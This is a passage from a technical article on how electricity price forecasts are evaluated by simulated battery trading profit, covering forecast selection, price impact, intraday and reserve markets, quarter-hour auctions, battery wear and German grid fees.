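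Longer training reduced the error to about 430 rupees. Taking the average price from the ordinary regression lowered regret from 6.55 to 4.86 lakh, but the ordinary regression alone had a regret of 4.45 lakh. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* points out that a linear model trained this way remains interpretable. An analyst can still read its coefficients, but they no longer give the best estimate of how wind or demand affects prices.

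Hirsch and Ziel add that researchers often design custom losses ad hoc, whereas proper scoring rules have a strong theory behind them. This criticism applies more to the factor of 3 in the directional loss than to SPO+, which has proofs linking it to regret.

A forecast trained for one battery may also suit another poorly, whereas general scores favour forecasts that many users can share. Retraining for each battery avoids this problem. Mukherjee and Panda retrained the SPO+ network for eight designs with different durations, efficiencies and costs, but the ordinary average had significantly lower regret in all eight. Smets and colleagues avoid retraining by testing the same 100 networks with each battery. Storage with less usable energy tended to do better with a lower exponent $p$.

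The extra computation depends on the market. Smets and colleagues estimate that solving their battery problem throughout training would take about 55 hours for one network, compared with under an hour for their own method. Their problem is much harder than day-ahead scheduling because they reschedule the simulated battery every quarter-hour and its ageing costs require integer variables. Mukherjee and Panda solved about a million day-ahead schedules during training in under seven minutes on one processor core.

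### Choosing among existing forecasts by past profit

A firm that buys forecasts it cannot retrain can instead simulate its own battery trading on each supplier's past forecasts and choose the supplier whose forecasts earn the most. This is also the better option when the trading rules are too complicated to include in training, or when the firm expects to change its battery soon. It works best with a few clearly different forecasts and a long history.

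The more forecasts the firm tries, the more likely it is to pick one whose profit was high by chance. Suppose 100 forecasts are equally good, and each one's daily profit varies independently around the group's average with a standard deviation of 10 EUR. The luckiest will appear to earn about 2.50 EUR a day more than the average over 100 days, and about 0.80 EUR more over 1,000 days. With only five forecasts, these gaps shrink to about 1.20 and 0.40 EUR. Smets and colleagues found that changing only a network's random starting values changed profits by around 10%, and by 30% for the battery with ageing costs.

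A firm can check for this by choosing a forecast on one period and measuring its profit on a later one. Choosing this way failed in both India and Germany. In India, the ordinary regression had the lowest regret of any single forecast in the validation year, but it would then have earned a firm 0.46 lakh rupees per MW a year less than the LASSO. The LASSO probably improved after the validation year because it had only a few months of past prices to learn from at first. In Germany, the SPO+ regression came first in the validation year but earned 368 EUR per MW a year less than the LASSO in the test.

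Past winners disappoint partly because they were lucky and partly because markets change. In Serafin and Nitka's German comparison, the best method in one year was never the best in the next.

A firm with several reasonable forecasts can average them instead of choosing one. The equal-weight average had the lowest regret in all four columns of the table. Weights based on past profit did no better. Averaging can change the schedule only when the forecasts disagree about it. The averaged forecast's regret was below the mean regret of its three components by 0.23 lakh a year on the third of days with the least disagreement and by 1.18 lakh a year on the third with the most.

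## How close is the simulated profit to what a real battery earns?

A real battery can earn considerably more than the simulated profit because it also trades in other markets. It can earn less because large orders move prices and real costs may exceed the assumed ones. Some of these differences change every model's profit by about the same amount, so they don't affect the ranking. Others change what the operator needs from a forecast, which can make a different model rank first.

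### When the battery's own orders move the price

The test settles every trade at the published price, as if the battery's orders had no effect on it. In reality, an unlimited bid to buy adds to demand and raises the price in the charging hour, and an unlimited bid to sell adds to supply and lowers the price in the discharging hour.

Suppose the prices without the battery would be 30 and 100 EUR/MWh, and each megawatt of orders moves the price by 0.005 EUR/MWh. A one-hour battery with a power of $Q$ MW then earns, before losses and costs,

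$$Q\big[(100-0.005Q)-(30+0.005Q)\big]=Q\,(70-0.01Q).$$

| Power (MW) | Price difference (EUR/MWh) | Profit (EUR) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 69.99 | 70 |
| 100 | 69 | 6,900 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 60,000 |
| 3,500 | 35 | 122,500 |
| 7,000 | 0 | 0 |

Profit peaks at 3,500 MW, where the orders have halved the price difference. The owner of a larger battery would leave part of it unused.

The assumed 0.005 EUR/MWh is close to a German estimate by Narajewski and Ziel (2021), in *Optimal bidding in hourly and quarter-hourly electricity price auctions*. They studied a company that trades a fixed volume every hour, rather than a battery, and used past supply and demand curves to calculate how its orders would have changed prices from 2018 to 2020. The company's average selling price in the day-ahead auction fell from 37.43 EUR/MWh for 1 MW to 36.78 for 100 MW and 32.55 for 1,000 MW. Its average buying price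 rose from 37.57 EUR/MWh for 1 MW to 42.82 for 1,000 MW.

These are averages over all hours, but a battery trades in the cheapest and most expensive ones. Narajewski and Ziel expect a larger impact when prices spike. Even so, the impact is negligible for the 1 to 10 MWh batteries used in most forecast comparisons, and probably modest at 100 MW.

If the battery's impact on prices is the same in every hour, it reduces profit equally for all forecasts that lead to the same trading volume. The ranking of the forecasts can change once the operator spreads a large order over several hours. Suppose a 1,000 MWh battery can sell at 7 p.m. for 100 EUR/MWh or at 8 p.m. for 98, before its own impact. Selling everything at 7 p.m. lowers that price to 95 and brings in 95,000 EUR, but selling 600 MWh at 7 p.m. and 400 at 8 p.m. brings in 96,600. If the 8 p.m. price were 92, the best split would be 900 and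 100. The best split depends on the difference between the two prices, so the operator needs a forecast that predicts this difference as well as which price is higher.

Many small batteries can have the same effect on prices as one large battery. According to *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026), Texas had 14.1 GW of batteries by July 2025, almost three times as much as in early 2023, and they discharged more than 7 GW during the evening ramp for the first time. Past prices reflect only the batteries that existed at the time, so a backtest on 2021 prices may greatly overstate what the same battery would earn when competing with a much larger fleet.

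A growing battery fleet lowers profits whichever forecasting model an operator uses, and it may also change how the models rank. If many operators rely on the same forecast, they all sell in the same hour and push down that hour's price. An operator whose forecast points to the next hour could then earn more. A backtest cannot show this because it tests each model alone.

### Trading again after the auction

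After the day-ahead auction, the operator can still change the schedule in the intraday market. The German intraday market includes another auction at 3 p.m. on the day before delivery and continuous trading until five minutes before delivery. Suppose the battery has sold 1 MWh for 8 p.m. at 100 EUR/MWh, and later the 7 p.m. hour trades at 120 and the 8 p.m. hour at 95. The operator buys back the 8 p.m. electricity, sells it for 7 p.m. instead and earns another 25 EUR from the same stored energy. Repeating this calculation whenever prices change is called the rolling intrinsic strategy.

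*Rolling intrinsic for battery valuation in day-ahead and intraday markets* (Oeltz and Pfingsten, 2025) tests it on German prices from June 2024 to July 2025. Each of the three batteries holds 2 MWh and makes at most one cycle a day. The table shows the average profit in EUR per day.

| Markets used | One-hour | Two-hour | Four-hour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Day-ahead only | 241.25 | 228.75 | 198.31 |
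| Plus intraday auction | 318.88 | 285.30 | 234.07 |
| Plus continuous trading | 401.44 | 339.15 | 274.54 |

The first row is the Oracle's profit, which assumes perfect knowledge of day-ahead prices. Trading in all three markets still earned the two-hour battery 48% more. A day-ahead simulation can therefore understate a real battery's income by much more than the difference in profit between most forecasting models.

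The extra income is partly hypothetical, because the intraday auction stage also assumes known prices. The continuous stage is more realistic because it uses recent trades to set a higher price for buying than for selling. Removing that gap would have raised the profit from continuous trading alone by 9%. But the simulation ignores the battery's effect on prices, and the intraday auction is small. On the German EPEX market in 2024, participants traded 11 TWh in the intraday auction and 291 TWh in the day-ahead auction. In Narajewski and Ziel's simulation, a company selling 1,000 MW only in the intraday auction received an average price of −61.20 EUR/MWh.

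Fraunhofer SCAI's *SCAI Battery Value Indicator* turns the same three stages into a daily index for one-hour, two-hour and four-hour batteries. A battery owner can use it to judge a trader's overall result, but it does not compare forecasts.

A British study, *Daily Episodic and Continuous Arbitrage Trading with Electric Batteries* (Hou and Bunn, 2024), reached a much less favourable result for continuous trading. It used data from 2019 to 2021 and a 1 MW battery that fills in an hour. With a round-trip efficiency of 92% and a transaction cost of £5, the battery earned £72.94 a day from day-ahead trading and £20.63, or 28% as much, from continuous trading.

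Hou and Bunn attribute this mainly to smaller price differences in the intraday market, but their figures suggest that forecasting mattered more. With perfect foresight, the battery would have earned £90.12 a day in the day-ahead market and £70.30 in continuous trading, a gap of about £20 out of the £52. They do not say which transaction cost these two figures include. The study treats continuous trading as a replacement for the day-ahead auction and uses one average price for each hour, so the operator cannot profit from reselling power for the same hour as its price changes. The study therefore doesn't contradict the German finding that intraday trading adds income to a day-ahead schedule.

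### Does a day-ahead mistake still matter?

Intraday trading can shrink the profit differences between day-ahead forecasts, because the operator can correct a bad choice of hours. Suppose the auction price is 100 EUR/MWh at 7 p.m. and 90 at 8 p.m., and the battery sells 1 MWh at 7 p.m. with forecast A or at 8 p.m. with forecast B. A earns 10 EUR more in the day-ahead test. If the two hours later trade at 101 and 91 on the intraday market, the operator using B can buy back the 8 p.m. electricity and sell at 7 p.m. instead, which also earns 100 EUR in total.

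Let $x_h$ be the electricity sold in the auction in hour $h$, negative if bought, and let $P^I_h$ be the intraday price. If the operator could trade every hour again at known intraday prices, without fees or a gap between buying and selling prices, the total profit before operating costs would be

$$\sum_h x_h\,(P_h-P^I_h)+J^*(P^I),$$

where $J^*(P^I)$ is the best profit at intraday prices. The day-ahead schedule appears only in the first part. If auction and intraday prices are equal on average, whatever was known before the auction, every day-ahead schedule has the same expected profit. A useful forecast would then have to predict the difference between the two markets' prices.

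Real intraday trading costs more and is less certain than in the simulation. In Oeltz and Pfingsten's test, the two-hour battery earned 340.93 EUR a day when it skipped the day-ahead auction and used only the two intraday stages, slightly more than the 339.15 EUR it earned with all three. That lead comes from a single day, and without each strategy's best day, the three-stage strategy earned more, roughly 334 EUR a day compared with 329 EUR. Day-ahead trading also made profits steadier, lowering their standard deviation from 310 to 215 EUR.

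A firm that trades intraday should therefore include those trades when it compares forecasts. Otherwise it may pay for a forecast whose advantage mostly disappears by the time of delivery.

### Why the price level matters for reserve

Batteries also sell reserve, which means being ready to help the grid operator keep the frequency at 50 Hz. *Storage Participation in Electricity Markets* (2025) models the European scheme for frequency containment reserve, which pays the battery operator for being available. The battery must deliver its full promised power once the frequency is 0.2 Hz from its target. *Functional Architecture of European Electricity Trading Markets* (2026) notes that a battery cannot use the same capacity for frequency response and intraday arbitrage at the same time. Reserve auctions take place in the morning, before the day-ahead auction, so the battery operator has to compare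 a reserve payment with an uncertain income from arbitrage.

For a battery that earns money only from arbitrage, the price level hardly matters. Le Roux-Tardif (2026), in *Price Information Is Not Enough*, tested this with a two-hour battery on 939 days of French prices. An operator who knew only the order of each day's prices, with their sizes replaced by a scale from 0 to 100, would have earned 59,700 EUR per MW a year, compared with 61,100 EUR with perfect foresight. If the operator's forecast was exact except that each day's lowest and highest prices were swapped, income fell to 28,600 EUR.

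Reserve payments change this. Suppose a battery with no losses or costs can buy at a real price of 30 EUR/MWh and sell at 100, and a reserve contract for the same day pays 75 EUR per MWh of capacity.

| Forecast | Predicted arbitrage income | Real arbitrage income | Choice | Income |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| A: right hours, every price 20% too high | 84 | 70 | Arbitrage | 70 |
| B: sells one hour late, level about right | 66 | 65 | Reserve | 75 |

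Forecast A earns 5 EUR more than forecast B in the usual test, but 5 EUR less when the reserve contract is available. Multiplying every predicted price by 1.2 leaves the best hours unchanged but raises the predicted price difference from 70 to 84 EUR, so the operator wrongly turns down the contract.

An equal error in every hour leaves the forecast price differences unchanged, but it can reduce profit when the forecast covers only the sale or only the purchase. Suppose the battery will be full tomorrow evening, when the price will be 100 EUR/MWh, and the operator expects to refill it the day after for 40. Selling then earns 60 EUR per MWh, less than a reserve contract that pays 65 and leaves the battery full. If the evening forecast is 10 EUR too high, selling appears to earn 70 EUR, so the operator sells and earns 5 EUR less than the contract would have paid.

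Small-scale evidence suggests that forecast errors reduce a battery's profit. *Economic Impact of Forecast Errors on BESS Participation*, a 2026 Swedish conference abstract by Ebrahimi, Mohiti Ardakani and colleagues, simulated an 80 kWh battery in the day-ahead market and three reserve markets using 2025 prices. A 20% bias in the price forecasts lowered profit by about 14.7% relative to perfect foresight. Raising the variance to the highest level tested, also 20%, lowered it by only 1.0%. Errors in day-ahead price forecasts reduced profit more than errors in reserve price forecasts.

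The result comes from one very small battery, one price zone and artificial errors. The abstract doesn't state whether the bias was the same in every market. If all prices and reserve payments were 20% too high, the choice between arbitrage and reserve would change only because the wear cost stayed fixed. The abstract also doesn't report how the same bias affects a battery limited to arbitrage, so it's unclear from the abstract how much of the 14.7% is due to reserve.

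### From hours to quarter-hours

SDAC, the project that couples Europe's day-ahead auctions, switched every bidding zone to quarter-hour prices at the auction on 30 September 2025, for delivery from 1 October (SDAC, 2025). Participants can still trade longer products. The Italian exchange, for example, announced 30- and 60-minute products alongside the new 15-minute ones (GME, *Electricity Market*, 2025).

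A one-hour battery can now start its block at a quarter past or half past the hour. Suppose solar output fades between 6 and 7 p.m. and the quarter-hour prices are 60, 80, 115 and 145 EUR/MWh, followed by 140, 120, 100 and 80 in the next hour. The hourly averages are 100 and 110, so an operator limited to whole hours sells from 7 to 8 p.m. at 110. An operator who can sell from 6.30 to 7.30 p.m. gets an average of 130.

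Tests on hourly data leave out this extra income and can also rank forecasts differently. A forecast that predicts both hourly averages perfectly but gives all four quarters the same price leads the operator to sell at 110 EUR/MWh. A forecast that is 15 EUR/MWh too high in every quarter but follows the rise and fall within the hour leads the operator to sell at 130 EUR/MWh. In an hourly test, the operator would have earned the same with either forecast.

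The intraday market gives a rough idea of how much a battery gains from trading in quarter-hours, because participants there can choose between quarter-hour and hourly products. Oeltz and Pfingsten's two-hour battery earned 296.60 EUR a day from continuous trading in quarter-hours, 23% more than the 240.43 EUR it earned in whole hours. The gain in the day-ahead auction could be larger or smaller. Le Roux-Tardif's French test covers the periods before and after the auction's switch to quarter-hours but combines the results.

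Models that learn from long price histories also lack enough data for now. Lipiecki and Weron's DDNN trains on the latest 1,449 days, and the European auction will not have produced that many days of quarter-hour prices until September 2029.

### Wear that depends on how the battery is used

Most of the profit tests deduct a fixed operating cost for each MWh or cycle. Mukherjee and Panda, for instance, deduct 1,062.5 rupees per MWh cycled, and *Improving Algorithmic Trading for BESS on Intraday Electricity Markets* describes its wear cost as a linear approximation. Wear in a real lithium-ion battery also depends on temperature, charge level and how deeply each cycle discharges it.

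A common way to describe the effect of depth is

$$N(\delta)=N_1\,\delta^{-k},$$

where $\delta$ is the share of the capacity used in each cycle, $N(\delta)$ is the number of such cycles before the battery wears out, and $N_1$ is the number of full cycles. If $k=1$, each MWh causes the same wear at any depth, which is what a fixed cost per MWh assumes. If $k$ is greater than 1, shallow cycles cause less wear per MWh.

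Suppose a 1 MWh battery costs 100,000 EUR and lasts for 4,000 full cycles or 12,000 half cycles. A full cycle uses up 25 EUR of the purchase price. Two half cycles move the same amount of energy but use up only 16.67 EUR. An operator who assumes 25 EUR per MWh at every depth will reject some profitable shallow trades.

If every forecast leads to one full cycle a day, a more realistic wear model changes all profits by roughly the same amount. The ranking of forecasts can change when the battery can cycle more often or only partly, because some forecasts lead to more trades than others. Forecast errors that vary from hour to hour create false price differences, and trades based on these differences add wear for little or no income.

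The number of cycles allowed can affect profit more than the forecast does. Oeltz and Pfingsten's two-hour battery, using only the intraday stages, earned 340.93 EUR a day with a limit of one cycle, 466.16 with two, 530.13 with three and 559.13 with four. Allowing the fourth cycle added 29 EUR a day. At a wear cost of 25 EUR per MWh, a full cycle of this 2 MWh battery costs 50 EUR, so using the fourth cycle every day would lose money.

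Manufacturers' warranties usually limit the number of cycles per year, not per day, so an operator can skip a poor day and run two cycles on a good one. Even choosing those days with hindsight raised profit by only about 3% in Oeltz and Pfingsten's study. A simulation can therefore use a daily limit with little error if the yearly total is right.

### Do German batteries pay grid fees?

The 40 EUR per cycle in Weron and Maciejowska's test is too high as a grid fee for most large German batteries, because the law exempts them. They argue that a battery counts as a consumer on the grid, and they take 40 EUR/MWh from the average fee for energy-intensive industry in 2024. They put the fee at 90 EUR/MWh for other businesses and 110 EUR/MWh for households.

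However, section 118(6) of Germany's Energy Industry Act exempts new storage for 20 years from grid fees on electricity that it takes from the grid, stores and later returns to the same grid. In 2023, parliament extended this exemption to storage that starts operating before August 2029. It does not cover electricity that a battery supplies to a factory behind the same meter. The exemption may also change, since the federal regulator began reviewing the whole fee system, including storage, in 2025.

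Even for a battery that has to pay, an average fee is a poor estimate of what one more cycle costs. Large German consumers pay partly for their highest demand of the year, so once the battery has charged at full power that year, another cycle may add little to that part of the bill. The study also applies the 40 EUR, a German figure, to Spain.

Without the 40 EUR assumption, the three-year profit lead of the averaged multiple-split forecast (MS-ave) over the point forecast in Germany shrinks from about 1,600 EUR to about 560 EUR. An exempt battery still wears out, so for a typical German operator the lead probably lies between those amounts.
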